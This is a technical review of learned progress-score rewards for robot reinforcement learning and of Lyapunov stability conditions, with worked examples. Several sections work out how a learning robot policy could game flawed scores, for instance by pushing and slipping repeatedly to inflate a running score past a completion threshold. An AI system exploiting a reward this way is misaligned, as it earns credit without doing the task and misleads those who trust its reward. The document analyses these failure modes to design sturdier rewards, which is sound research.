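Tan and colleagues use the term *hop* for Robo-Dopamine's label, the fraction of the distance still to go or already covered. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced VLAC, uses one formula for both directions. For frames i and j of a successful recording with T frames, the label is (j − i)/(T − i), so the divisor is always the time left after frame i. The table shows the correct labels for two states with progress 0.6 and 0.8.

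| Label | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Robo-Dopamine's hop | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| VLAC's signed change | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

A perfect hop model would therefore fail the reversal test, and an agent rewarded with raw hops could accumulate reward by moving back and forth near the end of a task. The tester has to undo the scaling before running the test. For VLAC, subtracting the output c from 1 gives the work left after the move as a fraction of the work left before it. These fractions should multiply to 1 around any loop.

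### Robo-Dopamine's running score

Tan and colleagues turn hops into a score by keeping a running total. If the current score is Φ and the model outputs a hop H, the new score is Φ + H(1 − Φ) when H is positive and Φ + HΦ when H is negative. They prove that the score stays between 0 and 1 as long as every hop is between −1 and 1, although a score in that range can still be wrong.

Suppose a peg is half inserted, so its true progress is 0.5. A push raises it to 0.6, a hop of +0.2, and then the peg slips back to 0.5. The correct hop for the slip is −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. The table shows the running score after repeated pushes and slips if the model always scores the push correctly but may underestimate the slip.

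| Rounds | Slip scored 0 | Slip scored −0.1 | Slip scored −0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

If the model scores the slip as 0, each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the score approaches 1 even though the peg makes no net progress. If it scores the slip as −0.1, the score settles at about 0.64 after each slip and 0.71 after each push. With the correct hop, the score returns to 0.5 after each slip. Even a running score that started out wrong would converge to 0.5, because its error shrinks by a third every round.

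This is a calculation from the update rule, and Tan and colleagues do not report a robot exploiting the rule this way. The shaping reward would not encourage the repetition, because the system subtracts the same stored number that it added one step earlier. But repetition could trigger the completion reward, which the robot receives once the score reaches 0.95. If the model scored every slip as 0, reaching that threshold would take 11 rounds. With pushes scored at +0.2, scoring every slip below about −0.013 would keep the score under the threshold indefinitely.

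There are some reasons to expect the model to score slips at or near 0. Tan and colleagues add training pairs labelled exactly 0 in which the two states are nearly the same, which teaches the model not to report progress in still scenes. Their prompt also instructs the model to answer 0% when the evidence is inconclusive, as it may be when the gripper hides the peg. In tests on real-robot videos, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the smaller version of Robo-Dopamine's model detected fewer than half of the cases in which a robot lost progress. However, Tan and colleagues show an insertion attempt in which a person moved the target board and the score dropped sharply when the robot missed. Large, visible setbacks are probably easier to detect than a peg slipping by a few millimetres.

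### Anchoring the score to the start and the goal

The full Robo-Dopamine system uses the running total along with forward and backward estimates, which compare the current state directly with the start and the goal. Once the reference image is fixed, each estimate is an ordinary score that depends only on the current state, so its changes sum to zero around any loop. The proof above constructed Φ in the same way, by comparing every state with one reference state.

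The system averages the two anchored estimates with the running one, and the next running estimate starts from that average. This nearly removes the problem with the peg. If the anchored estimates are correct and the model still scores every slip as 0, the average settles at 0.54 after each slip instead of climbing to 1. To reach 0.95, the policy would have to find states that the anchored estimates also overrate.

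Tan and colleagues also trained policies with each estimate alone, on the same three real-world tasks they used to test removing the shaping. Success fell from 85.0% with the full system to 70.0% with the running estimate, 65.7% with the forward one and 62.5% with the backward one. The running estimate did best, although it is the only one that repetition can inflate. They attribute its shortfall to errors that build up over long tasks, and say it captures small local changes well. Consistency around loops is therefore only one of the things a useful reward needs, and in these tasks it seems to have mattered less than sensitivity to small movements.

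The optional consistency check amounts to a loop test that compares the forward and backward estimates. If reversing a pair reverses the sign, the gap between the two estimates is the cycle sum of the triangle formed by the start, the current state and the goal. The system gives the new evidence a weight of exp(−α(gap/average)²), where "average" is the average of the two estimates and α is a sensitivity setting.

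Dividing by the average makes the check stricter early in a task than late in it. With α = 20, the value Tan and colleagues used in simulation, estimates of 0.1 and 0.2 get a weight of about 0.0001, so they have almost no effect. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.9 have the same gap but get a weight of 0.76. Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider precise guidance most important at the start. But it also makes the check weakest near 0.95, where an inflated score can trigger the completion reward.

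A low weight also keeps real losses of progress out of the score. Suppose the two estimates agree after each push of the peg but disagree strongly after each slip, perhaps because the slip leaves the peg at an unfamiliar angle. The system then counts the pushes and ignores the slips, so the score levels off at 0.67 even though the peg is back at 0.5.

### VLAC's signed changes

Zhai and colleagues use VLAC's signed change directly as the reward, without first accumulating it into a score. If the outputs matched the training labels, a robot could not gain net reward by leaving a state and returning to it. Each change would equal 1 minus the ratio of remaining work after the step to remaining work before it. Around a loop, these ratios multiply to 1, so their average is at least 1 and the changes sum to zero or less.

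But the total reward for real progress depends on how many steps the robot takes. Completing the first half of a task earns 0.5 in one step, 0.58 in two equal steps, and up to 0.69 in many small ones. This violates Ji and colleagues' macro-consistency and gives slow movement a small bonus, which discounting may or may not outweigh.

A trained model's scores may also differ from its labels. Zhai and colleagues train on both orders of every pair of frames, which encourages the score to change sign when the frames are swapped but does not guarantee it. They also set the label to 0 when two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels. A robot could then push an object forward quickly for a positive reward and let it drift back so slowly that each step scores 0. This too is an inference from the labelling rule, and they do not report observing it.

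They do test reversal, by accumulating the model's outputs along a video played forwards and then backwards. They score each direction with a rank correlation, where 1 means the accumulated values rise and fall in the right order. On robot recordings similar to the training data, a version of the model trained without a large collection of human video scored 0.96 in both directions. On unfamiliar videos of human hands, the same version scored 0.58 forwards and −0.41 backwards, so its outputs tended to indicate progress even while the task was being undone. Giving it one example of the task raised the backward score to 0.36.

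Rank correlation detects reversals with the wrong sign but not ones that are too small. A model that gave +0.2 for every step forward and −0.1 for every step back would get a perfect result in both directions, yet a step forward and back would still add 0.1 to the total score. Comparing the sizes of the forward and backward scores as well, after undoing the scaling, would need no new data.

Despite these weaknesses, VLAC worked as a reward on real robots, where success across four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. The policies had first learned from nearly 100 human demonstrations, and a separate output of the model detected when the task was done, so they may have had little incentive or time to discover a loop. A later model, InternRobotics' *VLAC Cut*, takes frames sampled from a video and returns a progress estimate for each timestamp. Differences between those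 estimates add up within a single video, but an estimate can depend on the surrounding frames, so a robot that returns to the same state may receive a different score the second time.

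## Which Lyapunov conditions a progress score should meet

Unlike loop tests, the Lyapunov conditions cover how high the score is and which way it moves. Some of them need changes to suit a policy that is still learning.

### Full marks only for finished tasks

The first condition, that V is zero only at the goal, means that Φ is 1 exactly when the task is finished. The goal here is a set of states, because the middle drawer can be open with the arm in many positions. Under this condition, opening the upper drawer must not earn a score of 1. Testing the condition requires a way to identify finished states without using Φ.

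Requiring unfinished states to score below 1 is too weak when any score above a lower threshold counts as success. With Robo-Dopamine's threshold of 0.95, an unfinished state that scores 0.96 meets the requirement but still earns the completion reward. Unfinished states must score below the threshold by a margin, because scores are noisy and a policy gets many tries. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 and are independent from frame to frame. A robot that holds still in an unfinished state with an average score of 0.91 has a 2.3% chance of passing 0.95 in any one frame, and about a 90% chance of doing so within 100 frames. If the average score is 0.85, the chance over 100 frames is about 1 in 35,000. Real errors in neighbouring frames tend to be similar, which gives the robot fewer independent tries, but a policy can also learn to reproduce a persistent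 error more easily.

The margin cannot hold up to the edge of the goal. A drawer that is 97% open looks almost the same as one that is 98% open, and a score that varies smoothly with the image cannot jump by 0.1 between them. The designer therefore has to leave a gap in which the score has no requirement to meet. For example, Φ might have to be below 0.85 when the drawer is less than 90% open and above 0.95 when it is at least 98% open.

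Existing models' scores can be wrong by much more than such a margin. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired the full instruction for a long task with a video cut short, so that every action shown was correct but work remained. On a scale of 0 to 100, Robometer's scores were off by 32.7 points on average. TOPReward, which uses a general vision-language model's probability that the task is complete, was off by 50.3. The test was small, with 15 altered cases across this and two other kinds of mismatch.

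### A score that rises under one policy

The decrease condition requires Φ to rise at every step one chosen policy takes from an unfinished state. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 when the forearm hides the handle would violate it. The condition is reasonable if the policy is known to finish the task, as a scripted controller or a fully trained policy might be.

The progress score Φ should not be required to keep rising while the policy is still changing, because Φ should fall when an early policy pushes shut a drawer it is meant to open. Each training update also produces a different policy, so a proof about the old policy does not cover the new one.

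Requiring the score to rise on all recorded behaviour would make it track elapsed time instead of progress. *RoboLongR* (2026) includes a baseline model trained in roughly this way, with a penalty whenever the predicted stage of the task falls between frames. Such a penalty discourages false reversals on clean demonstrations, but if the robot drops a part in a recording, it would teach the model to ignore the drop.

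### Some action must raise the score

The requirement for a control Lyapunov function is weaker and suits training better. From every unfinished state in the region, at least one available action must raise Φ. This condition does not depend on the policy, so it still applies as the policy changes, and it allows Φ to fall after a bad action.

This condition rules out false peaks, which are unfinished states where every action lowers the score. Suppose a robot has pushed a part into the wrong slot and Φ is 0.7, but pulling the part out lowers Φ to 0.5. A policy that followed the score would leave the part there. To meet the condition, the wrong slot must score lower than the state with the part back in the robot's hand. Potential-based shaping would not change which policy is best, even with the false peak, but a learner could take much longer to find that policy.

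Some action should also always raise Φ by at least a fixed amount δ, because increases of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on would never add up to more than 0.2. A policy that picks actions meeting this condition finishes within 1/δ steps, or 200 steps for δ = 0.005. A robot that receives 30 commands a second may barely move in one step, so a practical version of the condition would let a short sequence of actions produce the rise.

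One good action is enough to show that the condition holds at a state, but showing that it fails requires ruling out every action. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that comes close to checking the condition as a robot works. When progress stalls or the robot appears to skip a step, a predictive model generates four candidate action sequences, each with a 1.6-second video of the expected outcome. The progress model scores each video's last frame, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. If predicted progress falls in all four, the system discards them and generates more. In a toy tractor assembly task, planning raised completed assemblies from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10.

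If one of the four candidates raises the score, the condition holds at that state, provided the predicted video is accurate. If all four lower the score, the state may be a false peak, or the planner may have missed a good action.

### A region the robot does not leave

All of these conditions apply within a stated region, and they guarantee nothing if the robot can leave it. The usual solution is to define the region by the score, for example as all states with Φ of at least 0.3. If every such state meets the conditions, a policy that raises Φ at every step cannot leave the region, because Φ would have to fall below 0.3. A policy in training sometimes lowers Φ, so something else has to keep the robot inside, such as limits on the arm's movement or a person who resets the scene.

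The region must also exclude states from which the robot cannot recover. Once a robot has spilled the liquid it was meant to pour, no action can complete the task, so an accurate score cannot rise towards completion.

### Tasks that go backwards

The main objection to these conditions is that real tasks involve steps backwards. A robot may take off a lid it will have to put back, let go of a bowl to get a better grip, or pick up a second object exactly as it picked up the first. It seems that a score for such tasks must fall or repeat earlier values even when the robot does everything right.

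Progress can be measured by the work that remains. Let N(s) be the number of steps the best policy still needs from state s. N is zero when the task is done and positive otherwise, and it falls by one at every step of the best policy, so it is a Lyapunov function for that policy. It is also a control Lyapunov function, because the best policy's action always lowers it. Setting Φ = 1 − N/N_max, where N_max is the largest value of N in the region, gives a score between 0 and 1.

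Suppose the task is to put a spoon into a closed jar. The robot lifts the lid, sets it down, picks up the spoon, drops it in, picks up the lid and puts it back. N, the number of steps left, falls from 6 to 0. Lifting the lid makes the scene look less like the finished one, where the lid is on, but it reduces N by one.

If actions can fail, N becomes an expected number of steps, and it falls by one on average. Suppose a robot grips a handle successfully 80% of the time, after which 4 steps remain, while a miss costs one extra step to reposition before the next try. Then

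N = 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (N + 1),

which gives N = 5.5. A successful grip lowers N to 4 and a miss raises it to 6.5. The average is 4.5, exactly one less than before. So even under the best policy, an accurate score falls after a miss, and the decrease condition should apply to the average over possible outcomes. A test that flagged every fall in Φ would reject a good score.

The objection does apply to labels based on appearance or elapsed time. In a flawless demonstration, elapsed time and remaining steps give the same score. They differ from the first mistake onward, because the elapsed-time score keeps rising during the setback. Counting the steps to success in each recording has the same problem, since that count falls by one per frame even during a mistake. The expected number of steps to success does rise when a mistake happens, but estimating it requires many runs from similar states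 or a label that marks the setback.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, tested this on four real-robot tasks, with 30 annotated training recordings for each. An accurate score should be higher before a mistake than when the correction begins. A model trained on recorded steps to success got this right 29.6% of the time. Robometer was right 8.6% of the time, even though it put the frames of clean successes in almost perfect order. Qin and colleagues marked when each correction began and trained their own model to score nearby frames lower than earlier and later ones. It was right 74.0% of the time.

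They then used the scores to give more weight to useful parts of demonstrations when training policies. On average, the policies succeeded 80% of the time with their model, 63% with the model trained on recorded steps, and 41% with no weighting.

### When one image does not show what is done

The number of remaining steps depends on the full state, including anything the robot has already done that affects what is left to do. A single image may not show that history. In one task, Zhang and colleagues have a robot press a button eight times. The scene looks the same after the third press as after the fifth, so a score computed only from the current image must be the same.

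Any score computed from a single frame has a proven lower bound on its error. If two frames look the same but show different levels of progress, and they occur equally often, the average error is at least half the difference in progress, however large the network. In the button task, suppose the moments before each of the eight presses look identical and are equally common. Their true progress runs from 0 to 7/8, so even the best single score is off by 0.25 on average. The score also cannot rise from one press to the next, so it fails the decrease condition.

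Progress models can lose track of a task even when they see everything that has happened so far. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, some of which read the whole history, on 120 recordings of tasks that require memory. Average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 points out of 100. When the researchers described the current step by hand and set its starting score correctly, errors fell by 77% to 82%, but those hints contained much of the answer. When each model instead started from its own estimate for the previous step, errors fell by 7% to 70%.

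Their automated system uses one vision-language model to identify the current step and another to check that the step is finished before moving on. Robometer scores progress only within that step. This setup reduced Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3 without retraining.

Memory also matters for the policies themselves. *MOST* (2026) compared several kinds of task memory in robots that move around and handle objects. Policies trained to estimate the task's state from the current observation alone did worst on every measure, worse even than policies with no memory.

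A model also needs to represent uncertainty about the task's stage. Suppose it cannot distinguish a robot's first pick, with a score of 0.2, from its second, with a score of 0.7. Averaging the two scores gives 0.45, which is wrong in both cases. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, train a model that carries a memory from frame to frame and predicts a probability for each possible score. It then picks the likely score closest to its previous estimate. This prevents sudden jumps between stages, but an incorrect earlier estimate could keep the model at the wrong stage.

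With memory, Φ depends on both the scene and the stored information, so the Lyapunov conditions must apply to both together. A robot that returns to the same scene with a higher count of button presses has not completed a loop, because its memory has changed. But the rule that updates the memory also needs checking. If the rule counts a missed press as a real one, Φ rises without any progress.

### Teaching a score to fall

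Several models from 2026 learn from real setbacks instead of assuming that progress rises throughout every recording. *Event2Reward* uses about 100,000 robot recordings in which people and a language model marked where progress stalled, fell or recovered, without having to say by how much. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, training penalizes the model unless its score after the drop is lower, by a set margin, than its scores both before the drop and after the recovery. A missed grasp counts as a loss of progress only if the robot was already holding the object. Clean successes still get time-based labels, which set the overall scale.

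A comparison of training methods shows why the scale matters. A model trained further on the marked events alone satisfied 58.9% of comparisons in held-out failures, compared with 41.6% for time-based labels alone. But its scores varied by only 0.002 within a recording, far too little for a useful reward. Such scores could in principle meet a strict decrease condition, which is another reason to require a minimum rise. A model trained on both kinds of label satisfied 54.5% of comparisons, and its scores varied by 0.51.

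The combined score was therefore still wrong on almost half of these comparisons, yet it helped policies learn. On four simulated tasks, their success rate averaged over training was 36.7%, compared with 19.6% for time-based labels alone. On three real insertion tasks, policies trained for 30 minutes with the full system reached 60.0% success, compared with 37.8% using Robometer and 23.3% using only a completion reward. *Event2Reward* uses the score in potential-based shaping, which tolerates errors in it, so a score can be useful in training even when it is far too inaccurate to pass a Lyapunov proof.

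*ProgressFlip* gets its labels from people who take control when a robot is about to fail. It treats the period before the takeover as a loss of progress and the period after it as a recovery. The takeover does not reveal how much progress was lost, so the training requires only that the estimated change be negative by at least a small margin. When the training instead assigned an exact amount of lost progress based on elapsed time, the share of failures with a detected drop in a table-clearing task fell from 100% to 54%.

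The labels are still crude. Everything from the start of the current subtask to the takeover counts as failure, even if the robot began the subtask well. In a pouring task, people had to step in before the liquid spilled, so the recordings contained few clear examples of failure. Policies trained with *ProgressFlip* succeeded 52% of the time on that task, no more often than policies trained with the strongest earlier model. Across all six tasks, however, their average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 59.2% for policies trained with the earlier model.

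Grana divides a task into subtasks so that a setback in one does not erase progress on the others. If six of nine subtasks are complete and the seventh is half done, the score is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the robot then drops the screw it was inserting, the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the robot then carries a drill to the empty hole. The correct score stays at 6/9 during this movement because it does nothing to get the screw in.

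Annotators mark the boundaries between subtasks and the periods when the robot performs poorly or loses progress, and a fixed rule turns these marks into scores. Marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, while entering scores directly took 2.6 minutes. On 50 unfamiliar tasks, Grana's typical error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for the best alternative, a version of Robometer.

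Cao and colleagues also checked whether scores dipped during a failure and rose again afterwards. Scores from the released version of Robometer did so in 57.9% of failures in an airplane assembly task, and scores from a version trained on Grana's labels did so in 70.2%. With about three scores sampled after the start of each failure, random scores would do so 60% of the time.

Better scores also led to better policies, although the trials were few. In one round of airplane assembly training, the policy succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with Grana's scores used as weights and 6 of 12 without them. Grana's scoring relies on finished subtasks staying finished. If a wing falls off while the robot is inserting a screw, the score can still include credit for attaching the wing. In their survey of progress estimators, Zhang and colleagues recommend a memory that also records when earlier work has been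 undone.

A learning policy will also make mistakes that no one has recorded. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) addresses this by updating the progress model as the policy trains. One training term teaches the model normal progress from expert videos, and a second pushes its scores for the policy's own behaviour towards zero, with high uncertainty. This should reduce false high scores in unfamiliar states. But as the policy improves, its behaviour becomes more like the expert's, and the two terms then push the same scores in opposite directions. Tan, Adineera and Kim acknowledge that balancing the terms requires careful tuning.

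Their agent had the highest success rate on three simulated tasks, at 98.8%, 73.5% and 72.6%, but it beat the best alternative by less than one percentage point each time. They report that removing the correction substantially reduced success on the last task, which is more direct evidence that the correction helps. The evidence about the scores themselves is weaker. A plot shows Φ rising during a successful attempt and staying low during a failed one, but it covers only one example of each, and the text describes what the curves are "expected" to look like.

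## When value functions and rewards are Lyapunov functions

A value function gives the expected total future cost or reward of following a policy from a given state, and many progress estimators approximate one. Liang and colleagues' survey of robotic reward models lists progress models and value functions side by side. One entry, Robo-ValueRL, estimates the time left until a task is complete. The benchmark *RoboValue* (2026) uses "value model" for estimators of absolute progress, time to completion and relative progress.

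With a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting, the best policy's value function is the number of steps remaining, which is a Lyapunov function for that policy. But training usually discounts future penalties, and a discounted value function can rise at every step.

### The condition on a discounted value

Let ℓ(x) be the cost of one step from state x, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and let x′ be the next state under the policy. The cost-to-go V(x) is the discounted sum of all costs from x onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that sum into the first step and the rest:

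V(x) = ℓ(x) + γV(x′).

Solving for V(x′) and subtracting V(x) gives

V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x)] / γ.

V falls exactly where the current step cost exceeds (1 − γ)V(x), which is a weighted average of the current cost and all later ones. Without discounting, V falls by the full step cost, so the condition always holds.

Suppose the state is a single number x, the goal is 0, each step multiplies x by 1.02, and the cost is x². With γ = 0.9, each discounted cost is 0.9 × 1.02² = 0.936 times the one before, so V(x) = x² / (1 − 0.936), or about 15.7x². This V is finite, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, but x doubles every 35 steps. The condition fails at every x except 0 because (1 − γ)V is 1.57x², which is more than the step cost of x², so V rises by 4% per step. A network could learn this value function perfectly, and no one could tell from its accuracy that the system was moving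 away from its goal. With γ = 0.99, the cost would grow faster than the discount shrinks it, and V would be infinite.

A fixed cost of 1 for every unfinished step avoids the problem. If the policy finishes in N steps, (1 − γ)V equals 1 − γ^N, which is below 1, so V falls. If the policy never finishes, (1 − γ)V equals 1 and V stays level. This favours estimators of time to completion over estimators of discounted distance from the goal. But V may fall slowly when the goal is far away. With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps left, V is about 10 and the next step lowers it by 0.00003, far less than a network's typical error. With γ = 0.99, V is about 63 and the next step lowers it by 0.37.

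### Optimal policies that drift away

Even the best policy under a discounted cost may not approach the goal. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses a system with state x and control u, where the next state is x′ = 2x + u and each step costs x² + u². The best policy brings x to zero only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.25, x grows by 22% per step under the best policy, because control adds to the cost now, while most of the cost of letting x grow comes later and is discounted.

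*Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) uses the Bellman argument to calculate how far a policy can be from optimal and still reach the goal. Suppose the optimal cost-to-go is at most C times the state-dependent part of the step cost, and the policy's cost-to-go exceeds the optimal one by at most D times that part of the step cost. The policy is stable if C + D is less than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If C is 5, D must be less than 5 when γ is 0.9 and less than 15 when γ is 0.95.

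A policy can work even when its value function fails the condition. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables. The value function meets the decrease condition only when γ is at least 0.97, but the system settles at its goal for every γ outside the range from 0.02 to 0.12. For most discount factors, then, V rises at some states even though the policy works. De Brusse and colleagues also prove that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the best policy is stable exactly when adding some quadratic term to a multiple of the value function gives a Lyapunov function.

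### Requiring a decrease over several steps

Long and colleagues extend this correction to neural networks. They start with a trained policy and the value function learned alongside it, and train a second network to supply the correction. They also relax the decrease condition. V does not have to fall at every step, but a weighted average of its next M values must be below its current value:

[σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M·V(x_M)] / M < V(x₀).

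Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states under the policy, and the weights σ are nonnegative and average at least 1. The relaxed condition comes from *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard, 2022), which uses it for controllers that plan ahead.

If the weighted average is below V(x₀), at least one of the next M values must be below it too. The same argument applies from that state, so V reaches a new low at least once every M steps. The condition also rules out a policy that repeats a loop of states, because V cannot fall any further from the state on the loop where it is lowest.

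Suppose a robot's progress score Φ is 0.60. The robot loosens its grip to get a better one, which lowers Φ to 0.50, and then Φ rises to 0.75. With V = 1 − Φ, the values are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.25. The ordinary condition fails at the first step because V rises. With M = 2 and equal weights, the relaxed condition holds because the average of the next two values is 0.375, which is below the initial 0.40.

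The relaxed condition still guarantees that the robot eventually reaches the goal. With these weights, the sum of the current V and half the next V falls at every step, so it is an ordinary Lyapunov function. In the example, this sum goes from 0.65 to 0.625 during the regrip, provided V falls to 0.25 afterwards. Computing the sum requires knowing what the policy will do next, whereas the relaxed condition lets a designer keep a simpler score that dips.

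Long and colleagues tested policies from standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth until it stands upright. In the other, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states with M = 15, and at all 1,000,000 sampled cart states with M = 20. The researchers excluded a small region around the goal because trained policies often settle near it rather than exactly on it.

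These results are strong evidence from sampling, but not a proof. If the samples were independent, finding no failures among 10,000 would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the condition fails at fewer than 0.03% of states. A policy could still reach a state where it fails.

Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs for smaller controllers that they trained together with their Lyapunov functions, using software that proves bounds on a network's output. The proofs covered an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a path, each with two state variables, and a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six. Requiring a decrease over three steps instead of one increased the size of the proven region from 42.9 to 89.6 for the pendulum, but only from 21.8 to 23.9 for the vehicle and from 103.3 to 113.5 for the drone. The proofs also took longer, because the software had to bound every intermediate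 state.

The relaxed condition also weakens the safety guarantee. A system that starts in the proven region never leaves it under the ordinary condition, but under the relaxed one it may leave for a few steps before returning. If the region is meant to keep a robot arm away from a person, the designer needs a separate guarantee for those steps.

For progress scores, the relaxed condition would allow a regrip or a temporarily removed lid as long as the score recovers within M steps. But M may have to be large, since a three-second regrip at 30 commands per second takes 90 steps. The formal proofs covered at most three steps. The condition also assumes that the policy's next states are predictable. If a cup slips at random, V has to fall on average over the possible outcomes, as in the ordinary case.

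The relaxed condition allows both correct and false drops in the score, as long as the score recovers in time. It allows the drop *Event2Reward* intends when a robot loses an object, but also a false drop when the robot's forearm hides the drawer handle. It is therefore a better test of whether a policy will finish than of whether each change in the score is correct.

### Allowing only actions that lower V

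A designer who already has a Lyapunov function L can use it during training. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed limiting a learning agent to actions that lower L. If every available action lowers L by at least a fixed amount, the agent reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps, even if it chooses at random. If actions only sometimes lower L, the agent still eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, provided L is bounded above and the probability of a large enough decrease is always at least some fixed positive value.

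They tested this on a pendulum with a weak motor, defining L as the energy the pendulum still needed to swing upright. One agent could choose only between two controllers that always add energy. Some agents could also push with constant force in either direction, and others had no energy-adding controllers. The table gives results from tests during training.

| Available actions | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Average time in first 10 tests | Average time in last 1,000 tests |
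|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-adding controllers only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Energy-adding controllers and constant pushes | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant pushes only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

Having energy-adding controllers available did not guarantee success, because an agent that could also push constantly in one direction could keep the pendulum in a cycle that never reached the goal. But the restricted agent ended up slowest. Pushing against the motion near the end of each swing saves time by turning the pendulum round sooner. This briefly removes energy, so the restricted agent could not do it. A condition that allowed V to rise for a few steps might permit this faster strategy.

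In a simulated three-joint arm, the restriction cut the cost of the worst test by a factor of about 100 but raised the average final cost from 284 to 320. Perkins and Barto had to know the equations of motion for both systems, including the arm's inertia and the effect of gravity, and design the descending controllers themselves. They suggest that a function that works for a class of systems might reduce the need for exact knowledge.

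### Learning a Lyapunov-like reward from demonstrations

*Learning Stabilization Control from Observations by Learning Lyapunov-like Proxy Models* (Ganai, Hirayama and colleagues, 2023) learns V from recordings of an expert's states, without its actions or a model of the dynamics. A network is trained to output zero at the goal, avoid negative values, and fall at a constant rate c along the expert's path. If training succeeds, V equals c times the time the expert has left. The negative of V is then a time-based progress label, so an expert's hesitation counts as progress here too.

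The robot's reward is higher when V is lower, with a penalty whenever V rises. A robot that moves away from the goal and back is penalised on the way out but gets no matching bonus on the way back, which discourages loops. Rewarding low V also encourages staying near the goal. That suits the tasks Ganai and colleagues studied, such as standing upright, where the robot is supposed to stay at the goal. On the drawer task, this would again use the score itself as the reward, and could favour holding the drawer almost open.

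Their policies reached at least 85% of the expert's performance in every simulated environment, including a drone with twelve state variables. They also trained a policy in simulation to steer a small car, then ran it on a real one. It followed two paths better than a policy trained with a version of V that had to decrease but not at a set rate. This suggests that the rate of decrease carries useful information, although two paths are limited evidence.

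The designers did not need equations of motion, but they needed to know the goal state, measure the state variables and have an expert that reliably reached the goal. Ganai and colleagues call their function "Lyapunov-like" because they enforce the conditions only along the expert's recorded path, so the conditions may not hold in other states a learner visits.

### Adding the change in V to the cost

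Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it cannot help when the best discounted policy drifts away from the goal. Westenbroek and colleagues add the undiscounted change W(x′) − W(x) to the cost of each step from state x to state x′, where W is an approximate control Lyapunov function. When the discount factor γ is below 1, this can change which policy is best. For behaviour that never ends, it has the same effect on the ranking of policies as adding a cost of (1 − γ)W(x′) to each step. The same effect can make a robot wait instead of finishing a task, but here it helps keep the system near its goal.

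Westenbroek and colleagues prove that if at every state some action lowers W by at least the step cost, the best policy is stable for any discount factor. With a discount factor of 0, the learner only has to consider the next step, so it needs much less data. If W is less accurate, a larger discount factor lets the learner look further ahead and correct it.

They also trained a policy in simulation to swing up a pole on a cart, with γ = 0.999, and used its value function as W for training on the real cart. With γ = 0, the real system learned the task from one ten-second attempt. For a four-legged robot, they designed W from a very simplified model of its motion, and five minutes of real data substantially improved how well the robot followed commanded speeds. Both cases required a model or simulator that captured the main features of the dynamics. Using a W based on a poor model could lead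 to learning in the wrong direction.

### CLF-RL and its stability proof

*CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin et al., 2025) uses a control Lyapunov function (CLF), V, to reward a humanoid robot for following a planned walking motion. V measures how far the robot's position and speed are from the plan. One reward term is higher when V is low, and another penalizes the robot if V does not shrink fast enough. An ordinary tracking reward is the same for two robots with equal errors, even if one is correcting its error and the other is about to fall.

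The designers supplied the walking motion, computed from either a full model of the robot or a simplified one that treats it as an inverted pendulum. They obtained V by assuming that the tracking errors behave like a simple mass that the controller can push directly. They needed the motion and V only for training, and then ran the policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Li and colleagues report better tracking at high speeds and more robust walking than with standard rewards.

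Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) prove in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain assumptions, the best policy for such a reward is stable. They first consider a cost of βV(x), where β is a positive weight, plus a penalty whenever V shrinks by less than a fraction λ in one step. They assume that some known controller always shrinks V by at least that fraction. This controller would incur no penalty and would cost at most βV(x) / [1 − γ(1 − λ)] in total, so the best policy's cost-to-go J(x) can't be higher than that.

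Rearranging gives a step cost of at least (1 − γ + γλ)J(x), more than the (1 − γ)J(x) required for J to fall. So J is a Lyapunov function for the best policy, and it shrinks by at least a fraction λ per step. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, J is at most 5.3βV, and (1 − γ)J is about half the step cost. The result holds for any discount factor below 1, and would hold even without the penalty for slow decreases, since the βV term alone provides the required step cost.

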